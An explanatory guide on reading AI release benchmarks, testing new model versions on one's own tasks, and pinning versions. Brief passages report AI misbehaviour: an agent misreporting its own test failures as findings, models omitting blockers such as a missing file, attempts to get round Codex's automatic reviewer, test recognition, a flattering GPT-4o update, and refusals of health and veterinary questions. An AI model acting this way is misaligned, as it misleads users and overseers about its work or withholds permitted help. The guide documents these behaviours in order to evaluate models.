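The scores in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement are the highest the model reached at any effort setting. OpenAI ran the tests in its research environment or through its API, and notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output because its hidden instructions and tools differ. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol in the tables also differs slightly from the one in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Someone who uses ChatGPT at a lower effort setting therefore can't tell from the tables exactly how much better the new model will be.

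Scores also depend on the harness. OpenAI got its figure of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, in which it changed two settings to better match real-world performance. Someone whose software doesn't use those settings may get different results.

Sometimes part of a model's score comes from another model's answers. When Fable 5.1 refused to answer questions in a health test, OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 instead. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points, but Newsroom America reports that Fable 5.2's results left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over.

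A model's name may not be enough to identify it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, then updated them in October and published a new safety document for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Anyone who finds a score for "GPT-6 Sol" should check whether the model was tested before or after the update.

### Tied on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch's index combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Epoch also tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades each result against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

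In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models are roughly tied on Epoch's index, so a buyer who looked only at the index would have thought they were interchangeable. None of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, but its average on Epoch's tasks was the same as GPT-6 Astra's in October. The two Epoch rounds may not have used identical tasks, however. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough.

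Luck may explain part of the 17-point gap, because Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks. If a model's scores on individual tasks typically differ from its average by 25 points, the standard error is 7.5 points (25/√11) for its average over 11 tasks and about 11 points for the difference between two models. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this uncertainty, but another set of tasks could still produce a noticeably different gap.

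A score of 65% doesn't mean a user can accept 65 results in 100. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed that finding.

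Overall averages can also point a user to the wrong model for a particular job. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall but did badly at software engineering. GDPx has 206 tasks, or about 19 per field if they are evenly spread. A model that completed 2 of 19 could have a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 31%, so results for a single field are only a rough guide.

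Even the overall ranking can depend on how the tester builds the index. Le Recul found that many comparisons showed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beating GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61, but those scores came from an outdated version of an independent index. On the current version, the models were tied at 53.

### Right once and right every time

Many headline scores show how often a model is right on a single attempt. Artificial Analysis, for example, scores Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, on one answer per question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right consistently. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's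 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated attempts and variations, the average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Given several attempts, these five models could solve every task family, so they were failing at tasks they could do.

A single-try score of 97% can mean different things. If a model always fails on the same 3% of questions, a user can learn to avoid them. If its failures are random, it will get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). If the accountant asks such a model to copy 20 figures from receipts into a tax filing, there is only a 54% chance that all 20 will be right.

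That example is realistic in one respect, because 73% of the wrong answers on the exam involved visual perception. An accountant who gives the model scanned receipts has more reason to worry about errors than one who pastes in typed text.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, and ordinary easy questions should produce fewer errors. The drop from 96–98% to 85.8% is more informative than either level, because a score from single attempts would not have shown it.

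### A better score with a new fault

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

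A user could easily miss this fault because the new model's average is better. Suppose the accountant asks for a summary of a contract whose appendix won't open. If the old model usually mentioned such problems, the accountant may have learned to check only the summaries that came with a warning. With the new model, more of the bad summaries would come without one.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. People who use the model through other software may not have those instructions, so this result may not apply to them.

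Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, credits OpenAI with plainly reporting that the models had become less resistant to attempts to get round their safety rules. But Mowshowitz is not much reassured by level alignment scores. The challenges that models face should get harder over time, so on this view a model that only matches its predecessor's scores is falling behind those challenges. This matters most to a user who plans to give each new version more freedom.

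### How much weight a published score deserves

Published evaluations are most useful for judging rare failures. In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often models tried to get round a refusal from Codex's automatic reviewer, and found a rate of 0.29% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. If the rate is a share of trials, OpenAI must have run at least about 340 trials of GPT-5.6 Sol to get 0.29%. If GPT-6 Astra went through the same number without a failure, its true rate would be below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. At five checks a week, the accountant would need 68 weeks to collect as much evidence.

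Testers can also make comparisons that no single user could. Kelly and colleagues, for example, needed more than 39,000 answers, with at least four from each model to each question.

A published score is worth much less for judging ordinary accuracy on the user's own work. The shelf-life formula can give a rough estimate of its worth if t, the typical shift between versions, is replaced by d, the typical difference between a model's accuracy on the test and its accuracy on the user's tasks. Even a test with unlimited questions is then worth at most p(1 − p)/d² of the user's own checks, where p is the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time and d is 0.10, that is nine checks.

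Epoch's results suggest that d could be about that large. If two models have equal index scores and each independently differs from the index's prediction by d, the gap between them will typically be d × √2. A gap of 17 points then implies a d of about 12 points, which would make the published score as informative as about six checks. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only one gap, measured in grading points rather than right answers. But on these figures, the accountant's own results would count for more than the published score within two weeks.

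Developers also choose which of their own results to publish, and they sometimes grade their rivals' models. OpenAI ran the Claude models on its own health test, with its GPT-5.4 as the grader. Such results can still be accurate. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", yet its tables put the model behind three Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index. Google researchers made Humanity's First Exam, and Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, points out that no Google model came top. Faisal names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the winner. Bias in what a developer decides to test is harder to detect, because every published number can be accurate while the user's kind of work is missing.

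Customers' praise in an announcement is even weaker evidence, since the developer selects it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Niko Grupen of the legal software company Harvey called it a significant improvement on complex legal work. Eleven weeks later, Grupen said that GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many tasks in Harvey's legal benchmark. Both statements may be true, but a lawyer could not have told from the first how many of those tasks GPT-6 Astra was failing.

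Familiar test material can inflate scores too. OpenAI was concerned that models might have already seen the software flaws in ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so it built a second version from flaws less than three months old. On the new version, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%, though the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

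The evidence supports using published evaluations to learn about dangerous or rare behaviour and to choose which version to try, but it doesn't support dropping checks on a particular kind of work because a model scored well on something else.

### Reading a release document

A user can get most of the value from a release document by looking for four things.

1. Which version did the developer test? Look for the exact name, the date, the effort setting and any special harness. If the scores are the best at any effort, as GPT-6 Astra's are, someone on default settings should expect somewhat less.

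2. Which tasks did the test contain? Find the result closest to your own work and give it more weight than the overall score. None of the 40 rows for GPT-6 Astra is specifically about tax or bookkeeping, so the accountant should treat them as worth a handful of checks at most.

3. How many trials did each model have? Look for the number of questions and the number of attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. By the earlier formula for comparing versions, it would take about 10,700 answers from each model to detect a difference that small reliably. Without the number of trials, it is safer to treat such scores as a tie.

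4. What got worse? Read the text as well as the tables, and look in the system card for words such as "regression" and "more likely". Someone moving to GPT-6.2 Astra would learn that it more often leaves out obstacles. The accountant could then give it a contract with a missing appendix and see whether it mentions the gap.

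## Testing a new version on one's own tasks

The accountant can learn how a new version handles familiar work by giving it tasks with known answers. A regression set is a fixed collection of such tasks that a user gives to every new version. The user collects the tasks, groups them by how much harm an error would do, gives them to the old and new versions several times and compares the results task by task. The user then adopts the new version, limits it to some kinds of work or rejects it.

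Few software developers seem to test a new model on their own tasks when they switch. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects responded when providers withdrew the models they used. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks or evaluates output. Some developers may have tested by hand without writing it down.

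### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when each change to a system tends to have a large effect, but detecting smaller effects takes more tasks. Two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes, and each task should have a reference solution that does pass. For the accountant, the best source of tasks is work that somebody has checked, rather than filings that nobody queried.

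Mistakes in the answer key or the grading can easily outweigh a real difference between versions. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. One grading rule rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991…. After researchers fixed such problems and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

A set of only the old version's failures can't reveal negative flips, and it makes any new version look good. Suppose a model gets a task right 70% of the time, and the accountant adds the task to the set on a day when the model fails. The same model will probably pass it next time, and so will a new version that is no better. The set also needs ordinary successes. The accountant should rerun the old version alongside the new one instead of relying on its recorded results, and must do this before the provider withdraws the old version.

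### Grouping tasks by the harm of an error

In a single overall score, a clumsy letter counts as much as a wrong tax filing. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that users write "production contracts", rules that a model's output must meet, with a threshold for each. Users then sort the test tasks into risk categories and set up a gate that holds back an update for review if any category misses its threshold. In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce valid JSON (a strict data format) every time and commit no security violations.

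One reason to score groups separately is that the same update can affect them very differently. Of the questions Qwen 2.5 answered correctly in Sheng and Lu's tests, Qwen 3 got 2.6% wrong in school mathematics, 12% in one set of programming problems and 29% in a broad test of knowledge.

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They wrote 25 prompts about authentication, data validation and structured output, and ran each three to five times through Claude's web interface. Authentication code and database functions stayed stable, but results on the JSON tasks changed a good deal between models. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the required Python, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list. Any of these could break a program that expects a fixed format.

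The trial was small, the researchers graded it largely by hand, and some of the comparisons were between a small model and a large one rather than between successive versions. The trial shows that the method can find problems, but not how common they are. Chishti and colleagues also chose their thresholds by intuition and left open how to set them properly.

A small set of tasks can't enforce a precise threshold. Suppose a version must get at least 38 of 40 tasks right, or 95%, to pass. A version with a true accuracy of 95% fails about a third of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 90% passes 22% of the time. Missing the threshold by one task is therefore a reason to run more tasks rather than reject the version. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) recommend a fixed limit on how often severe harms may happen, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for them. A regression set can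 show that a version has broken such a limit, but if the limit is very low, passing is weak evidence that the version meets it.

### Running each version more than once

*Beyond the Mean* gave Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each to measure how much chance distorts a comparison of single runs. Comparing one run of each version missed 42% of the questions on which accuracy had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were noise. Three runs per question gave fairly consistent measurements (a reliability of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). These were small open models, and larger ones may vary less from run to run.

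More runs can't make up for having too few tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. If a user runs each version K times on N tasks, the variance of the measured difference in accuracy is

(D + P/K) / N

P is the prediction noise per task, and D is how much the true difference between the versions varies from task to task. Extra runs reduce only the P/K term, while extra tasks reduce the whole expression.

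Giving both versions the same tasks also helps, because a hard task is then hard for both. Wang gives the example of 164 programming problems that models get right about half the time. If two models answer different problems of the same kind, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. If they answer the same problems once each, 8 points is enough. Averaging many runs on the same problems reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

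Wang also found that success rates on individual questions tend to follow a regular pattern, in which a model gets most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong. A user can therefore estimate how many flips would occur even if the model had not changed. If the accountant's tasks follow the pattern, an unchanged model that is right 85% of the time will seem to lose about 13 of 200 tasks between two single runs and gain about as many. Scoring each task by the majority of three runs reduces the apparent losses and gains to about nine each.

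### A worked example

Suppose the accountant has 200 tasks and runs Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 three times on each, with the same documents, instructions and settings as in everyday work. A model passes a task if at least two of its three answers are right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 156 | 14 | 170 |
| Old version wrong | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Total | 178 | 22 | 200 |

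Accuracy has risen from 85% to 89%. The compatibility score is 156/170, or 0.92, so the negative flip rate is about 8%.

An exact McNemar test can tell the accountant whether the rise might be luck. It ignores the 164 tasks on which the versions had the same result and looks at the 36 on which they differed. If neither version were better, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 14, in either direction, is

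p = 2 × [C(36, 0) + C(36, 1) + … + C(36, 14)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.24

where C(36, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 36. A split this uneven would happen about one time in four between equally good versions, so the test hasn't shown that the new version is better. The 95% range for the change in accuracy runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real four-point gain, with flips as common as they are here, the accountant would need about 880 tasks.

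Some of the 14 losses may also be luck, since even an unchanged model would have about nine. The accountant can check by running both versions several more times on those 14 tasks and counting only the new results. Reading the answers also helps, because a wrong figure is more serious than a date in an unexpected format.

Whether to switch depends on which kinds of work the losses affect. The next table divides the same 200 tasks into three groups and compares two ways the 14 losses could be spread across them.

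| Group | Tasks | Old version right | Gains | Losses, if spread out | New version right | Losses, if all in filings | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client letters | 100 | 84 | 13 | 10 | 87 | 0 | 97 |
| Contract summaries | 60 | 50 | 7 | 4 | 53 | 0 | 57 |
| Tax filings | 40 | 36 | 2 | 0 | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 170 | 22 | 14 | 178 | 14 | 178 |

If the losses are spread out, adopting the new version is reasonable. It does slightly better in every group, and the errors it introduces are in work where they do little harm. The accountant should still check every tax filing. The new version lost none of the 36 filings that the old one got right, but that only rules out a loss rate above about 8%, and the limit for skipping the check is 0.4%.

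If all the losses are in tax filings, accuracy on filings drops from 90% to 60%. A McNemar test on that group alone, with 14 losses and two gains, gives a p-value of about 0.004. Multiplying by three to allow for testing three groups raises it to about 0.013. The accountant therefore has strong evidence that the new version is worse at filings, although its total score is the same as in the other case.

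Checking every filing reduces the damage but may not remove it. Suppose the accountant's checks catch 95% of errors and each missed error costs £5,000. In 100 filings, the old version makes about ten errors and the new version about 40, so the average cost after checking rises from £2,500 to £10,000. If a mistake costs £100 in a letter and £200 in a summary, the new version saves about £3,600 on 100 unchecked letters and 100 unchecked summaries. That is less than half the £7,500 it adds on filings, so the accountant should use the new version for letters and summaries and keep the old one for filings.

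### Reducing the grading

At two minutes an answer, grading one answer to each of 200 tasks takes nearly seven hours. Testing every flagship release from OpenAI and Anthropic, at one every 19 days, would take about 127 hours a year, or about 380 hours with three answers per task. It would be more realistic for a small firm to test only new versions of Opus, about six a year, which would take 40 hours with one answer per task.

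One comparison needs no grading for correctness. Abbas and colleagues' drift statistic measures how often an update changes what kind of response a system gives. Let g(x) be the kind of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The drift between versions t and t + 1 is the probability that the two outcomes differ:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

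A user estimates D as the share of tasks in the regression set where the kind of outcome changes. If Opus 5 asked for a missing appendix in six of 200 tasks and Opus 5.5 went ahead without it, D would be at least 0.03. The accountant wouldn't need to know the right answers, so the comparison could also include hundreds of old requests that nobody has graded.

The statistic misses any change in the content of an answer. In the worked example, if both versions answered all 200 tasks, D would be zero despite the 22 gains and 14 losses. A high D isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may be right to ask for the appendix. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend using D to find requests that need inspection, and scoring correctness separately. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the statistic on real models.

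Another option is to have a language model grade the answers, but its verdicts can change too. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models each grade the same answers ten times, keeping each grader's version fixed and using its least random setting. On MT-Bench, the graders scored answers from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari recorded how often the higher-scoring of two models' answers to the same question changed from one run to another. On Arena-Hard, the graders chose the better of two answers directly.

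| Grader | MT-Bench: leader changed | Arena-Hard: verdict changed | Average MT-Bench score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | 4.9% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.13% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.2% | 5.2% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 3.6% | 7.64 |

Three of the four graders changed the MT-Bench leader between 5% and 15% of the time, counting changes from a lead to a tie. These figures cover only the first question of each conversation, because the graders saw the follow-up questions without their context.

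These changes mostly cancelled out in the totals. On Arena-Hard, no model went from beating the benchmark's reference model overall to losing to it, or the reverse. Stable totals are less useful to someone with a regression set, who needs to know which individual tasks went wrong. If two runs of a grader disagree on 5% of answers, regrading 200 unchanged answers will alter about ten verdicts, and some will look like negative flips. A grader that compares answers with a known solution may be steadier than one that judges which answer is better, but Ayyagari didn't test this.

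Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and graders from two model families. In the study, 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models held up in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held up with all the graders. Graders' average scores also differ by almost two points, so a user who changes grader between versions could mistake the difference for a change in the model. It is safer to save the old version's answers and have the same grader mark both sets.

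A person can correct for a grader's mistakes by marking a sample of answers by hand. Suppose the grader passes a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If it passes a share o of all answers, the true accuracy is

(o − f) / (s − f)

With s at 95% and f at 30%, a rise in the grader's pass rate from 85% to 89% means true accuracy has risen from about 85% to 91%. The accountant should estimate s and f separately for each version, because a new version that writes more persuasively might cause the grader to pass more wrong answers. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe a more sophisticated Bayesian version of this method, which works with limited human grading, in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. They used it to choose replacement models for a commercial question-answering service that handles 5.3 million interactions a month.

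For the accountant, a sensible compromise is to let a model grade everything and then check by hand the tasks whose grades changed between versions. Reading both versions' answers to 36 such tasks takes about two and a half hours. Checking a random sample of the other tasks would help catch errors that the grader passed in both versions.

### Falling back to the old version

If the new version is worse at one kind of work, the user can keep sending that work to the old one. In the example where all 14 losses are in tax filings, using Opus 5 for filings and Opus 5.5 for everything else gives 190 right answers out of 200, compared with 178 for Opus 5.5 alone. This recovers the 14 lost filings but loses the two filings that only the new version got right. 190 is a slightly optimistic estimate, because the accountant chose how to split the work using the same tasks that measure the split's success.

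When the losses aren't confined to one group of tasks, the user has to predict which individual tasks the new version will get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for this on updates to small open models. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the best signal was the new model's confidence in its answer. On harder mathematics and programming, the more useful signals often compared the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same text.

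They then sent the 10% of tasks that looked riskiest back to the old model. Choosing tasks at random would have caught about 10% of the negative flips. The table shows the results of choosing tasks with a signal that compares the two versions.

| Update | Tasks | Negative flips caught | Change in accuracy compared with using only the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to Qwen 2.5 | School mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
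| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Programming (MBPP) | 30.8% | None |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming (HumanEval) | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The signal caught more flips than chance in all three cases but clearly improved accuracy in only one. Going back to the old model also loses right answers that only the new model gives, and these losses can cancel out the repairs. The one clear improvement, for Gemma 2 on HumanEval, was small. The signal caught five of 17 negative flips (29.4%), and the net gain was about three problems out of 164.

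Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a user who had to choose one in advance might do worse. All the models in the main comparisons had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models are likely to have. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's internal probabilities or activity, which users of closed models generally don't have in full.

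The accountant could instead run both versions on important tasks and check only the tasks where their answers differ. This works best when each task has a single right answer, such as the tax due on a filing. In the worked example, the versions would disagree on the 36 tasks that only one of them got right, and perhaps on some of the eight that both got wrong. Checking these 36 to 44 tasks would leave at most eight errors in 200. The accountant would have to pay for two models, and would still miss errors when both versions give the same wrong answer.

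The accountant can fall back on the old version only while the provider keeps it available. After that, the accountant can use another model for tax filings or go back to doing them by hand. According to *When the Model Retires*, only 4% of the changes to open-source projects added a fallback or a layer of software that makes it easier to switch models.

### What one person can do with 20 tasks

Grading 20 tasks at two minutes each takes 40 minutes, or about four hours a year for someone who tests every new Opus. A set this small can catch a disastrous change. If a new version fails 10% of the time, 20 independent tasks have an 88% chance of including at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is 64%, and at 1% it is 18%. If all 20 answers are right, the user can rule out failure rates above about 14% with 95% confidence.

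Testing on one's own tasks is a poor way to decide which of two similar versions is better. If the new version made no gains, it would have to fail six tasks that the old one passed before a McNemar test gave a p-value below 0.05. Reading every failure is therefore more useful than counting them. If the new version applies last year's tax rate, that one example is enough to justify checking the rate in future filings.

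The choice of the 20 tasks depends on their purpose. To look for dangerous changes, the accountant might use ten tasks where an error would be expensive, five ordinary successes and five past failures, including a contract with its appendix missing. To estimate accuracy on contract summaries, the accountant should draw all 20 at random from past summaries. With a typical shift of five points between versions, the accountant's earlier record was as informative just after a release as about 23 checks of the new version. Testing 20 random summaries would nearly double that information on the first day. Ordinary checking would take four weeks to add as much.

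A test of 20 or even 200 tasks can't rule out an error that occurs once in a thousand tasks, or show how the new version will handle kinds of work that aren't in the set. Anthropic warns that tests can create false confidence if they don't match real use. For example, an accountant who tests a new version only on domestic filings won't learn how well it handles filings for new clients with overseas property.

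A regression set also becomes less informative if the user keeps adjusting instructions until the new version passes it, because the instructions may then suit those tasks but do little for others. The accountant can guard against this by setting some tasks aside until the instructions are final. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one that reflects how the work has changed. The accountant could add a few newly checked tasks to the fresh set each month and leave the permanent set unchanged, so that results remain comparable across versions.

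## Pinning a dated version and watching for silent changes

The accountant's test results stay useful as long as the tested version stays in use. Pinning a dated version can extend that time for anyone who uses a model through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a provider. A pinned version still needs watching, because the provider can change how it runs the model.

### How pinning works

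Every request to a model includes the model's name. Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025), in *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, compare two ways of writing it:

```
model="gpt-4o"
model="gpt-4o-2024-11-20"
```

The upper line names an alias, so OpenAI looks up which version it stands for when the request arrives. If OpenAI has moved the alias, the program gets its answers from a different model even though its code hasn't changed. The lower line names a snapshot, so every request goes to the same version until OpenAI shuts that version down. Requests then fail, which is a nuisance, but the user learns that the model is gone.

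Many programmers use the alias. Mahmoudi and colleagues searched 200 open-source projects for "code smells", habits that don't break a program but make it less dependable. They found unpinned models in 72 projects, or 36%. Those projects averaged 34 unpinned requests each, probably because programmers copy the same line from place to place. The researchers checked 23 of these findings by hand and agreed with 22. A follow-up study of 692 projects, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found at least one of nine code smells, including unpinned models, in 73.5% of them. The detection tool missed about 28% of the smells in a hand-checked sample, so the real share is probably higher.

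A model's name doesn't always show whether the version is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its model names starting with the 4.6 generation. If the accountant's software requests claude-opus-5, it is using a pinned version, even if the programmer never thought about it. OpenAI's *Changelog* calls chat-latest a snapshot, but also says that OpenAI will regularly update the model behind that name, so software that requests it isn't pinned to one version.

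### What the providers promise

The next table compares the three providers' terms, using Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's list of shutdown dates and Google's definitions of its model names. Lifetimes run from the release date, or the date in the model's name, to the shutdown.

| Provider | What a snapshot promises | Minimum notice of withdrawal | Lifetimes of text models |
|---|---|---|---|
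| OpenAI | A dated name refers to one version | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, sometimes only two weeks for previews | 12 to 30 months for those now awaiting shutdown |
| Anthropic | Fixed weights and configuration, but the infrastructure around them may change | 60 days | 12 to 15 months for 2025 models with a retirement date |
| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Two weeks for previews | 16 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but under two months for Gemini 3.7 Flash |

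Keeping one version for a year helps someone who checks slowly a lot. Anthropic says it won't retire Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, a year after its release. At five checks a week, the accountant could collect 260 checked summaries in that time, enough for a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points if the model is right 90% of the time. When the accountant moved to every new Opus, the margin never fell below about 7 points. If none of the 260 summaries contained a serious error, the accountant could also rule out a serious-error rate much above 1%.

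Longer notice lets users test a replacement more thoroughly. The accountant can check about 43 of the replacement's answers in 60 days, or about 130 in six months. OpenAI doesn't always give six months. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January, three months later. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but its list gives no reason in this case. Programs can look up a model's shutdown date, which is safer than relying on somebody to read an email.

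Google sometimes redirects requests for a stable model to a newer one, so the requests still succeed. According to Google's release notes, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash was 56 days old at the time, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it that would last until the end of December. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash on the same day. The release notes contain no earlier warning of either change, though Google may have emailed customers. On 1 December, Google announced more withdrawals and automatic routing involving Gemini 4 Argon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

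These redirections defeat the purpose of pinning. In Yu and colleagues' relevance tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash misjudged about 5% of the cases that 3.7 Flash had judged correctly. A program that requested 3.7 Flash but was redirected to 3.8 would make those errors without any sign of a problem. APIs generally return the name of the model that answered, so a program can detect a redirection by comparing that name with the one it requested.

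In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed February 2026 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google kept the model running until June, but a buyer can't count on getting extra time.

### What chat users can choose

Chat apps usually offer a short menu of models or modes, whose names work like aliases. One way for ChatGPT users to spot a change is to check OpenAI's changelog for updates to chat-latest, which points to the model that paying ChatGPT customers have. OpenAI last updated chat-latest on 24 November 2026. But 9to5Google reported in 2025 that the Gemini app gave no indication when Google updated its 2.5 Pro model.

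In the best-known silent change of this kind, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 without announcing it, because it expected the effects to be subtle. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The menu showed the name "GPT-4o" throughout. The following week, OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

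OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. That month, OpenAI also shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave programmers the version used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows programmers had 91 days' notice. GPT-4o's dated snapshots have stayed available to programmers for almost a year longer, but they aren't quite the model ChatGPT users had.

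Those users lost what they had learned about where GPT-4o was useful and how to phrase requests to it. Many had also grown attached to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes their campaign to save the model and one critic's response. The critic, Terre, argued that the campaign was a symptom of how well GPT-4o had learned to please people. Experience with a model has some value, but fondness for it is poor evidence that its answers are right, especially when it flatters its users.

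In *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic advises people in this position to remember that it has usually deprecated models about a year after release. The company hopes to make old models publicly available again one day, but has set no date.

### What pinning does not freeze

Pinning a version does not protect users from faults in the serving layer, and Anthropic had several of these in August and early September 2025. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. Follow-up questions tended to go to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Other faults put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and occasionally excluded the most likely next word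 from a model's options. In an account published that September, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found unexplained changes in a pinned model. Huang asked ten models about twenty moral dilemmas, varying details such as the order of "yes" and "no" or whether the question was "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?". Huang separately compared answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in June and August, using the same model name and command-line program. The main comparison covered 768 matched trials.

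| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with thinking, at low effort | 59% | None |
| Influence of the order of the options, thinking off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Influence of asking "oppose" instead of "approve", thinking off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary medicine | Answered | Began to refuse |

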